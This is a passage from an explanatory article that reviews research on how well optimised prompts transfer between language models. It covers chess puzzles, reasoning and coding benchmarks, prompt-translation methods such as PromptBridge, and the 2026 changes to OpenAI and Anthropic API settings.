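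The rewriting model supplies the wording, while the source model contributes only its answers. Those answers can lead to advice that would help any model, such as considering checks first, or to fixes for one model's habits, such as a reminder about the answer format. Both raise the source model's score, and GEPA, like AutoPrompt, doesn't check whether a prompt works on other models.

### Chess puzzles and eight models

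Lesort and colleagues' benchmark has 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimisation and half for testing. The model receives the position in a standard text notation, the side to move and the legal moves, and must reply with one move. Puzzles are one to five moves long, and the model sees each position separately. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the solution.

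Lesort and colleagues ran six optimisers on each model where possible. Two only add worked examples to the prompt, one only changes the instruction, and three, including GEPA, can do both. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs, in percent, and the gain calculated from those means.

| Model | Plain instruction | Best optimiser | Native gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | 0.06 |
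| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | no improvement | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | 0.84 |

Only Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite had statistically significant gains. The other four got little or nothing from prompts optimised for them.

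Lesort and colleagues took one prompt from each of seven models, choosing the one that scored highest in any single run on the test puzzles. They took none from GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the original instruction, but they included it when they tested each prompt on the seven other models. Of the 49 pairs, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5 each improved significantly with at least one other model's prompt, although Haiku had no significant gain from its own. But Haiku gave identical answers in repeated runs, so Lesort and colleagues counted any gain on it as significant, however small.

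Many of these changes are small. Jev's prompt was the only one that helped all seven other models, and its gains ranged from 0.18 points, or one puzzle out of 559, to 3.10 points on DeepSeek, or about 17 puzzles. Of the 47 pairs whose scores changed, 31 improved. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least that many gains would occur about 2% of the time. Without Jev's prompt there are 24 gains and 16 losses, and the same calculation gives about 13%. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, but the pairs share prompts and baselines, so the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest.

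The prompt optimised for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. This may be because Flash Lite benefited more from worked examples than from new instructions. On Flash Lite, the four methods that relied heavily on worked examples gained between 6.1 and 7.6 points, while GEPA, whose prompts here were mainly instructions, gained 0.7, and the instruction-only method gained 2.8. One of the best method's three prompts for Flash Lite was just the original sentence followed by three solved puzzles.

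The simplest method for adding worked examples lowered the mean scores of four models, even though it chose the examples separately for each. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 8.5 points. Flash Lite's prompt may therefore have lowered other models' scores because they respond badly to examples in general, not because of its particular examples.

Jev's success may have a related explanation. Unlike a chat model, Jev chooses from a list of options, in this case the legal moves, so it can't give an illegal or unreadable answer. All the feedback on its failures was therefore about chess, which may have kept its prompt closer to general chess advice. But GEPA's prompts in this study also contained formatting instructions and assigned the model a role. Lesort and colleagues didn't test which parts of Jev's prompt helped the other models.

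Even the chess advice may not help much beyond puzzles. Lesort and colleagues had three of the models play short games against the chess engine Stockfish, and the prompts that had improved puzzle solving did not significantly improve the average quality of the models' moves.

### Eleven models on a reasoning test

A larger exchange gave less encouraging results. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, researchers at Meta used GEPA to optimise a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, separately for each of eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The task was ANLI, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other ten models, using 400 test items.

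Over these 110 pairs, accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average with the borrowed prompt than with the target's baseline prompt, or roughly six fewer correct answers in 400. The targets gave the same answer with both prompts on 90.4% of the items, so the borrowed prompts changed about 38 answers in 400. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, a borrowed prompt fixed about 16 answers on average and spoiled about 22. Some changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, which would make both numbers lower.

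For a single pair, a net loss of six answers among 38 changes is about what chance would produce. The average over 110 pairs is less noisy, although all of them use the same 400 items. Exchanging prompts between two models could also help one and not the other. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, was an outlier and changed almost half of its answers when given the prompt from Llama 4 Maverick.

Another experiment in the same appendix tested whether a prompt affects different models in the same way. The researchers took ten varied prompts from a GEPA run on GPT-4.1 and gave them to all eleven models. For each item, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's log-odds, which show how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another's. Missing data may account for part of this disagreement. On ANLI, the interfaces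 of the six hosted models left out between 13.5% and 51% of the label probabilities, and the researchers filled such gaps with a low value.

They also tested whether a borrowed prompt makes the target behave more like the source. For each item, they compared the difference between the two models' original log-odds with the shift that the borrowed prompt caused in the target. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. However, both quantities subtract the target's original log-odds, so a prompt that only makes the target less confident can produce a positive correlation, whichever model it came from. Repeating the calculation with the log-odds of a model that did not supply the prompt would show how much of the 0.71 depends on the source.

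### DeepSeek's prompts on Llama and GPT-4.1

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRACE, an optimiser that uses much the same loop as GEPA, with two main differences. It shows the rewriting model three successes alongside three failures, so that the revision doesn't undo what already works. After five revisions in a row fail to improve the score, it has the rewriting model shorten the prompt and replace specific details with general guidance.

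Shi and colleagues optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite them. They then tried the same prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They also ran GRACE on GPT-4.1 itself, so one can calculate what share of the gain the transferred prompts kept. The other figures are GPT-4.1's accuracies in percent.

| Task | Initial instruction | Prompt from DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1's own prompt | Share of gain kept |
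|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 43.00 | 52.00 | 94.50 | 17% |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.86 | 80.71 | 85.00 | 65% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 93.68 | 93.68 | 95.79 | 0% |
| Recommending films | 75.00 | 92.14 | 97.14 | 77% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.00 | 82.50 | 96.50 | −47% |
| Average | 74.31 | 80.21 | 93.79 | 30% |

The borrowed prompts raised GPT-4.1's average by 5.9 points, about 30% of the 19.5-point gain from its own prompts. That percentage may be slightly too low, because Shi and colleagues report the best test result among several finalists, which inflates the scores for GPT-4.1's own prompts.

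The shapes task shows how much a readable prompt's performance can depend on the model. The DeepSeek prompt scored 97% on DeepSeek-V3 but only 52% on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 can do the task, since it scored 94.5% with its own prompt.

A prompt's effect also depends on the target model. On the belief task, the same prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.5 points and raised Llama 3.3's by 6.75. Across the five tasks, Llama's average rose from 77.93% to 85.17%, and about two thirds of that improvement came from film recommendations. That task asks which film best goes with a given list, so perhaps the prompt described what counts as a good match in the test, which any model could use, though Shi and colleagues did not test this.

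### Checklists for reading images

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to optimise prompts for models that answer questions about images. Most optimisers show the rewriting model only the question, the wrong answer and the right one. Liu and colleagues also show it the images on which the source model failed. The rewriting model first describes what is relevant in each image without being shown the answers, then summarises what the source model tends to miss, and uses this summary to rewrite the prompt, which remains plain text.

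These prompts read like checklists. The one for charts says to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. Another, for photographs of everyday scenes, says to look for small or partly hidden objects.

Liu and colleagues optimised prompts on three other models and used them unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B. These prompts scored an average of 71.5%, 72.1% and 73.1% across eight sets of questions. Prompts optimised on Qwen3.5-4B with the same method averaged 75.0%, which is 1.9 to 3.5 points higher. On questions about charts, two of the three transferred prompts scored higher than the one optimised on Qwen3.5-4B.

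Liu and colleagues instead emphasise that all three borrowed sets beat the 70.3% scored by prompts that a rival optimiser, TextGrad, had found on Qwen3.5-4B itself. But another rival, DSPy, scored 72.0% on that model, better than one of the borrowed sets and almost level with a second. Some of TextGrad's prompts were also weak. One, used in a test of reading text in photographs, instructed the model to ignore any text that it couldn't verify visually.

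The transfer comparison doesn't include Qwen3.5-4B's score with the starting prompt, so it gives the transfer gap but not the transfer gain. It also tests only one target model, which is closely related to the rewriting model, Qwen3.5-9B.

### Examples cut to the minimum

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* describes a search that shortens a prompt only by deleting text. The starting prompt has 1,749 characters and uses worked examples to show a model how to turn requests for Python code into logical formulas. The search removes one piece at a time and keeps each cut if the model still produces the expected formulas for two test requests. On average, it removed 65% of the characters.

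The researchers did this on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, then ran each shortened prompt on the other five. With the temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its next token) at zero, 22 of the 30 pairs produced usable output. Those 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy, and the average over all 30 is about 57% if the eight failures count as zero. Five of the failures came from the prompt shortened on Qwen 2.5 32B.

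The best evidence that the cutting caused these failures also comes from the same model. When the researchers repeated the search on it at a temperature of 0.5, the search stopped at about 97 tokens instead of 63, and the longer prompt worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. But the shortest prompt, about 29 tokens from Llama 3.3 70B, still worked on four of the five other models at a temperature of zero, so which pieces remain probably matters as much as how many.

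A shortened prompt could also work better on the target model than on its source model. At a temperature of 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.4% with its own shortened prompt, while three other models scored 100% with the same text. These percentages come from ten attempts at two requests, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

### Personality profiles

Optimisers can also search for prompts that change a model's character. In *Profile-LLM*, Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025) looked for profiles of an imaginary person that make a model show more of one personality trait. A profile can cover the person's career, values, hobbies and typical behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the profiles and played them.

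The search method, OPRO, gives the rewriting model earlier prompts and their scores instead of individual failures. In each round, the model received the three best profiles so far and wrote eight new ones, for a total of 120 or 200 profiles per trait.

The scores come from TRAIT, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question has four responses, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. Dai and colleagues count a question towards the score only if the model picks a high-trait response to both the original wording and a paraphrase. The table gives the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered this way. The middle column shows the score for the better of two earlier kinds of personality prompt.

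| Trait | No personality prompt | Better earlier prompt | Optimised profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38.6% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 61.5% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| Extraversion | 28.9% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| Agreeableness | 51.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Neuroticism | 16.3% | 43.4% | 87.0% |

Optimisation made a large difference only for neuroticism. For the other traits, an earlier prompt did almost as well. Chat models learn to be calm and helpful, so neuroticism may be the one trait here that an ordinary description can't easily bring out.

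Dai and colleagues then gave the profiles unchanged to seven other models: four sizes of Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Mistral 7B. The small models showed only limited personality with these profiles, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the approach suits mid-sized models better.

A weak result on a small model can mean that the profile suits only Llama 3.1 8B, or that the small model is bad at playing any role. Telling these apart requires comparing the borrowed profile with one optimised for the small model itself, which Dai and colleagues did by repeating the search on every target. If the small model's own profile does no better, the weak result comes from the model rather than the transfer. They also found that larger models express complex traits better, which suggests that model ability is at least part of the problem.

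The test measures choices between written responses, not how a model behaves in conversation. A profile could raise the score by making it obvious which responses to pick. Dai and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the rewriting model open-ended situations instead of the multiple-choice questions. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B a second questionnaire, in which it rated statements about itself from 1 to 5. The optimised profiles came first or second on every trait. But the model's answers depended on the order of the statements, so the results are averages over 15 random orders.

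### Why some prompts transfer and others don't

Shi and colleagues' results show most directly that transfer depends on the task. With the same optimiser, source and target, borrowed prompts produced between −47% and 77% of the gain from prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 itself. The size of this native gain doesn't predict the share that transfers. The native gain was largest on the shapes task, where the borrowed prompt produced only 17% of it.

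Many researchers expect general advice to transfer better than fixes for one model's errors. This is plausible, but so far it is mostly an inference from reading the prompts. The image checklists contain general advice and transferred fairly well, and the chess prompt that helped every other model came from a system that couldn't make formatting errors. None of these studies separated a prompt's general advice from its specific fixes and tested each on other models.

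GRACE's prompts offer some indirect evidence that shorter, more general prompts transfer better, because GRACE is designed to replace specific details with general guidance. Shi and colleagues compared them with prompts from PromptAgent, an optimiser that relies on failures alone. On DeepSeek-V3, GRACE's prompts gained 16.7 points and PromptAgent's 12.0. The same prompts gained 7.2 and 2.1 points on Llama 3.3, and 5.9 and 2.4 on GPT-4.1. GRACE's prompts therefore kept about 35–43% of their original gain, compared with 18–20% for PromptAgent's. But the two methods differ in several ways, so the shortening and generalising may not be the reason.

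Prompt length doesn't have a consistent effect on transfer. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, prompts that kept more of the original text generally transferred better. In most other methods, though, a longer prompt contains additional instructions or examples, which may not suit another model.

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. The chess study used a minimal instruction, which is easy to improve on. *Surrogate Fidelity* used a system prompt that already explained the task, and Liu and colleagues used a rival optimiser's prompts. The transfer gap instead compares borrowed prompts with native ones. On average, the borrowed prompts scored lower, by 13.6 points on GPT-4.1 and by 1.9 to 3.5 points on Qwen3.5-4B.

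In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the prompts for all eight models, and it may give similar advice whichever model's failures it reads. If so, some of the apparent transfer between models comes from Gemini's own knowledge of chess, which it could have written down without seeing any failures. Lesort and colleagues could check this by asking Gemini for chess advice directly and adding its answer to the exchange as another prompt. This would cost little, since their whole study cost about $800.

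## Rewriting prompts when a deployed model is replaced

When a provider replaces a model, companies that built software on the old one can reuse its prompts unchanged, as in the exchanges above, or search for new ones. Because the prompts are text, they can also edit them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, describe a way to learn the edits from examples. (This is a different team from the one behind POST.)

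### How much an old prompt loses

*PromptBridge* calls the loss "model drifting" and measures it as a transfer gap. One test used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with prompts optimised on each model. GPT-5 solved 99.39% with its own prompt and 96.95% with the one from Llama 3.1 70B, a gap of 2.4 points. Llama solved 79.47% with its own prompt and 68.70% with GPT-5's, a gap of 10.8 points. The paper also gives 68.70% as Llama's score with an ordinary default prompt, so GPT-5's optimised prompt gave Llama no gain over the default unless the two entries repeat a single result.

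A prompt optimised on one model helped two others slightly on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in real code repositories. Optimising the prompt on OpenAI's o4-mini raised that model's share of solved tasks from 38.6% to 42.2%. The same prompt raised o3 from 32.0% to 33.4% and Llama 3.1 70B from 6.6% to 7.6%. The team did not report results for prompts optimised on o3 or Llama for this test, so it is unknown how the o4-mini prompt compares with one optimised for each model.

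### Learning the edits from pairs of prompts

PromptBridge works in three stages:

1. Take 54 programming tasks. For each one, search for a good prompt on the old model and another on the new model.
2. Show GPT-5 the pairs and have it summarise how the new model's prompts usually differ from the old model's.
3. For a new task, give GPT-5 the old prompt, the summary and the name of the new model, and have it write a revised prompt.

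The third stage needs no scored examples from the new task. The search in the first stage is a reflective optimiser similar to GEPA, with GPT-5 as the rewriting model. It ranks prompts by

0.8 × performance + 0.2 × behaviour.

The behaviour score mostly checks whether the code parses and defines the required function, with smaller deductions for risky commands and leftovers such as debugging output. On the 54 calibration tasks, performance means how closely the answer's text resembles a reference solution. A correct program written differently can therefore score badly, and some of the learned edits may only make a model produce text closer to the reference.

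The method assumes that similar edits suit many tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues took prompts optimised for the old and new models on five benchmarks, turned them into vectors with a text-embedding model, and subtracted each old-model vector from its new-model counterpart. The differences pointed in broadly similar directions, which suggests that the edits have something in common but doesn't show that the common part improves the scores.

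### Gains over reuse and fresh search

In the main test, prompts were moved from GPT-4o to six other models. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over five programming benchmarks. Some of these means were calculated from the individual results. For the third column, GPT-5 rewrote the old prompt, given only the benchmark and the name of the new model.

| New model | Old prompt | One rewrite by GPT-5 | PromptBridge | Fresh search |
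|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 38.9 | 40.6 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 29.8 | – |

PromptBridge beat the old prompt on every model, by 0.9 to 6.3 points. It achieved about 87% of the gain from a fresh search on o3, and did better than the fresh search on o4-mini. Most of its lead on o4-mini comes from one benchmark, CodeContests, and 24 of the 54 calibration tasks came from the same collection. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were nearly equal.

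The old prompt is a weak baseline, because the paper says that it can also be viewed as a default prompt. The table therefore shows that PromptBridge improves on an ordinary prompt, which is different from rescuing one that someone had carefully tuned for GPT-4o. The SWE-bench test did start from a tuned prompt. There, PromptBridge raised o3 from 33.4% to 46.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 7.6% to 8.8%. (The paper's abstract calls the o3 result a 27.39% improvement, but by the paper's own formula it is 37.7%.)

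A single rewrite by GPT-5 gave much of the benefit without any calibration. On five of the six models, PromptBridge scored at most 2.9 points higher than this rewrite, and on one of those five, Llama 3.1 8B, it scored slightly lower. On the sixth model, o3, GPT-5's rewrite lowered the CodeContests score from 48.6% to 31.9%.

PromptBridge could also make results worse. In a programming system of four cooperating agents, the team replaced the model behind one agent at a time, and the converted prompt did worse than the old one in four of six cases. The largest loss came when Llama became the planning agent's model, with accuracy falling from 92.1% with the old prompt to 87.2% with the converted one. But edits learned from programming helped somewhat with travel planning. Given the itinerary's cities and background information, o3 produced a fully valid plan for 13 of 180 requests (7.2%) with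 these edits, up from 6 (3.3%).

### What the calibration costs

The search runs for up to 20 rounds, with up to 20 questions per round and 10 rewrites per question. That makes at most 4,000 rewrites per task and model, or 432,000 for 54 tasks and two models, though the search skips questions the model already solves. A company does this once for each pair of models, so it is more worthwhile with hundreds of prompts to convert than with one.

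The conversion also needs a strong rewriting model. Llama 3.1 70B's average score on two of the benchmarks was 45.0% with the old prompt and 52.2% when GPT-5 wrote both the summary and the new prompt. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, the average fell to 36.9%.

### Searching on a cheap model

PromptBridge is useful if a fresh search for every prompt would be too expensive. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) makes the search itself cheaper. The IBM team ran GEPA using the cheapest model in each group to answer the test questions, a step that used over 96% of the tokens, and a strong model to rewrite the prompts. They then used the finished prompt unchanged on more expensive models.

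They made 48 comparisons between the cheap prompt and a prompt from a search run entirely on the target model, using four tasks and eleven models. The cheap prompt did at least as well in 36 of them. Search costs fell by a factor of 5.6 to 14 for the OpenAI and Claude targets, and by 25 to 54 for Gemini, whose models write long reasoning for every test question. The table shows some of the results, with scores in percent and the cost of one search in brackets. HotpotQA questions require combining documents, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HoVer asks for the documents needed to check a claim.

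| Task and target | Starting prompt | Cheap search | Search on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.6 | 59.4 ($7.3) | 50.4 ($102.0) |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 58.0 ($10.5) | 56.6 ($564.5) |
| IFBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 67.9 ($3.0) | 66.6 ($32.6) |
| HoVer, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.0 | 58.3 ($10.2) | 62.1 ($81.3) |
| IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 69.7 ($7.4) | 71.2 ($274.8) |

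Across all 48 comparisons, prompts from the cheaper search scored an average of 2.8% higher in relative terms. But giving less weight to noisy results puts the average difference slightly below zero, so it is safer to say the two kinds of search did about equally well. The worst of the 48 results was for HoVer on Haiku, 6.1% below the target's own prompt.

These comparisons change two things at once, because in the full-price searches the target model also rewrote the prompts. An extra experiment on IFBench, which ran all four prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, separates the two changes.

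| Model answering during the search | Rewritten by Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39.5% ($1.95) | 54.6% ($3.11) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% ($22.17) | 56.0% ($28.52) |

With Sonnet 5 as the rewriter, searching on Haiku itself scored only 1.4 points higher than searching on nano and cost nine times as much. With the weaker rewriter, the difference was 7.6 points, so searching on the cheaper model needs a strong rewriter. On HotpotQA, replacing Sonnet 5 with Haiku as the rewriter lowered the score on Haiku from 53.7% to 44.8%, no better than using nano for everything.

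Some target models did not benefit from prompt search. On IFBench, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with the starting prompt than with the prompt from either search. Oved and colleagues also warn that the cheap model must be able to do the task at least occasionally. If every candidate prompt scores about zero, the scores can't be used to choose between them.

A prompt found by a cheap search can cost more to use. The median length of these prompts was 1.29 times that of the prompts they were compared with, and they can lead to longer answers. For mathematics problems on Haiku, the extra tokens would use up the $13 saved on the search after about 4,400 queries. In four of the twelve cases, the prompt from the cheap search cost no more per query, so the saving was permanent.

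Oved and colleagues suggest that prompts move well to stronger models because the rewriter has to spell everything out for a weak model, and a stronger model easily follows explicit instructions. Their prompts do contain more words like "must" and "never", but nobody has deliberately varied how explicit the prompts are and measured the effect on transfer. The HumanEval gaps in *PromptBridge* are consistent with this explanation, with a small loss from Llama to GPT-5 and a large one in reverse. However, GPT-5 already scored close to 100%, so the choice of prompt could make little difference.

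### Keeping the meaning and changing the format

An Amazon team decided in advance which parts of a prompt to edit. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, divide a prompt into three parts:

- Semantics: what the task means, including definitions and labelling rules.
- Structure: what the output must look like, such as a JSON schema (a fixed layout of named fields that a program can read).
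- Interface: the provider's conventions, such as the chat template and the role of the system prompt.

Their software keeps the semantics word for word and searches over the other two. It reads a description of the new model, generates candidate prompts and rejects any whose output isn't valid JSON or breaks a policy. It ranks the rest by accuracy minus a penalty for risks such as unstable output. Most searches settled within 8 to 13 trials.

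The task was to fill in product attributes, such as a laptop's screen size, from online shop listings, with separate codes for "not stated" and "not applicable". The dataset has 128,000 labelled items. The table shows results for text-only prompts. Scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Costs are in US cents per query.

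| Model | Reused prompt | Translated prompt | Expert's prompt | Cost, reused → translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | 76.61 | 0.039 → 0.047 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | – | 0.52 → 0.62 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | 77.38 | 1.71 → 1.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | – | 5.12 → 16.24 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | – | 5.12 → 16.24 |

Translating the prompts raised scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points, roughly matching the experts, and cut the human work from about 60 person-days per model to two. But on the Claude models, it tripled the running cost for a gain of about half a point. The larger gains reported in the paper come from prompts that add product images.

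Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while schemas and provider-specific formatting need rework. Their experiments don't test the first claim directly, because the software never changed the instructions about meaning. A proper test would also rewrite the definitions for each model and check whether scores rise. Still, the reused prompts scored within 1.5 points of the translated ones, so the definitions can't have become useless on the new models.

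The split is plausible because definitions and labelling rules are in ordinary language, which all these models learned from similar text, while output and interface conventions come from each company's later training and software. For instance, the Amazon team lists plain JSON as the usual output for Nova models, but Markdown with JSON for Claude. Llama 3 has a special "ipython" role for tool calls, which GPT models lack.

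Errors in the two parts also have different consequences. A new model that interprets "colour" slightly differently gets a few items wrong. But if it puts a friendly sentence before the JSON, a program that expects only JSON may be unable to read any of its answers, even when every value is correct.

Companies can also take the output format out of the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer structured outputs, in which the customer supplies the schema separately. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, a guide for coding agents that carry out model upgrades, treats changing schemas and tool definitions as a separate job from changing the model and its prompts.

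### What providers tell customers to re-test

The Amazon prompts define a task. Many real prompts also include instructions on how to work, such as how much to write or when to ask permission. These instructions can go out of date even when their meaning is clear, and providers' advice on changing models is mostly about them.

Some instructions in old prompts make up for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the model reads dense charts and screenshots much more precisely, so workarounds for vision in older prompts "might no longer be needed", though image tools still help with the densest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often prescribe too much of the process because earlier models needed more help. With GPT-5.5, this detail can make answers mechanical or keep the model from finding a better approach.

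Other instructions have a different effect on the new model because its defaults are different. GPT-5.6 writes more concisely than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests checking whether "Be concise" now makes answers too short. Settings outside the prompt also need checking. Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same effort level, and its default level is lower, so Anthropic recommends retesting the levels.

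Newer models may also follow instructions that older ones partly ignored. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends checking the instruction files that a coding agent reads, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to them and may stop work early if they conflict. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* gives the example of a support prompt with conflicting instructions to always refund within policy and never refund without escalation. Anthropic now provides a command that audits prompts for such problems.

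OpenAI and Anthropic have given different advice about where to start. In its guide to GPT-5.5, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, OpenAI told developers to treat it as a new model family and begin with the smallest prompt that still works. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model works well with existing Opus 4.8 prompts and lists the behaviours that most often need tuning.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and running the same tests after each change. In a sample of its own coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. The company calls these ranges directional. They are a reason to try shorter prompts, but OpenAI's guide doesn't break them down by type of instruction, so they don't show which instructions to cut.

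### The price of a repair

Unlike a soft prompt, a text prompt has wording that someone can edit, so it can still be worth keeping if it does badly on a new model. How portable it is therefore depends partly on what it takes to fix it. That can be a single request to a strong model, a search costing $3 to $11, or two days of an employee's time.

Every repair also needs a set of test questions with known answers, which may cost more than the editing. Without such a set, a company that accepted GPT-5's rewrite of a prompt for o3 would not have noticed the 17-point loss on CodeContests.

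## What the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces accept in 2026

Those repairs all require that the customer can send the model different text. A request to OpenAI's or Anthropic's API contains text and usually some settings. In 2026 both companies removed some settings from their strongest models, and Anthropic often recommends writing an instruction in the prompt instead.

The table compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September. It is based on documentation from early November 2026, mainly OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* (a full list of request fields) and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

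| What the customer can send, set or receive | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes |
| Images | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors in place of tokens | No field for them | No field for them |
| Custom temperature or top_p | No | No |
| Log-probabilities | No | No field for them |
| Prefill | No documented option | No |
| Forced tool call | In the general list of fields | No |
| Output schema | Yes | Yes |
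| Reasoning effort | Yes, except "none" | Yes, but never off |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | OpenAI is closing the service | Not in the release notes |

Top_p, like temperature, affects how the model picks its next token. It limits the choice to the most probable tokens. With prefill, the customer writes the first words of the answer and the model continues it. A tool is a function in the customer's software, such as a weather lookup, that the model can request. A forced tool call makes the model request one. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

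OpenAI's interface accepts text, images, audio and files as message content, depending on the model. Anthropic lists text and images as input for Claude Opus 5, and text as output. Customers therefore can't submit a trained soft prompt through either interface.

Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", with the full text encrypted, and the customer's program includes these blocks in later requests. Anthropic decides which models can read which blocks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can use reasoning from Opus 5 but not from the Fable models. Reasoning can therefore move between some models, but customers can't read the encrypted text, and they can't write or edit the blocks.

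### Settings that Anthropic replaced with instructions

Anthropic removed settings in steps, each time starting with a new model. The table shows the first model on general release without each setting.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setting removed | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefill | Output schema or instructions |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Custom temperature, top_p and top_k | Instructions |
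| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Fixed budget of thinking tokens | Effort level |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Turning thinking off | Lower effort level |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Forced tool calls | Instruction plus a strict schema |

Older models still accept some settings that newer ones don't, so customers lose those settings when they upgrade. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, still accepts prefill, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, does not.

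Prefill was itself a text input. A customer who wanted JSON could start the answer with an opening brace, which made the model very likely to continue in JSON. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* gives a substitute for each common use. A schema can fix the format, and a request in the system prompt can stop the model from opening with pleasantries. The customer can continue an interrupted answer by quoting it in a new message and asking the model to carry on. Customers can still send the same text, but it now reaches the model as part of a request instead of as the start of the model's answer.

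Anthropic recommends prompting in place of temperature and the related sampling settings, and notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Still, researchers often set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation when comparing prompts. Without that option, a customer may need to run each prompt several times to tell a real difference from noise. Anthropic's own API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 sets a temperature, but the reseller OpenRouter ignores the setting and the request succeeds, so a customer may not notice that the temperature has no effect.

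### A parameter replaced by a sentence

Forced tool calls are the clearest case of text replacing a parameter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejects them, and Anthropic's guide to the model shows the change with a question about the weather in Paris. The old request named the weather tool in a separate field. The new request leaves the choice of tool to the model and adds "Use the get_weather tool." to the question.

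The old field guaranteed that the model would call the tool, but Anthropic warns that with the new request the model can answer without calling it. The new request also marks the tool as "strict", which ensures that the inputs match the required format if the model does call it.

A small failure rate can matter in long tasks. If the sentence works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a job that needs 50 calls gets all of them about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The program can check for a missing call and ask again, which it didn't need to do before.

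The change also makes tool use depend on how well a prompt transfers between models. A forced call worked the same way on every model that supported it, but a sentence that reliably triggers the call on one model may work less well on the next, so it needs testing whenever the model changes. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests adding a system message partway through the conversation when the application requires the call, but that message is still a text instruction.

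### Log-probabilities across the GPT-5 models

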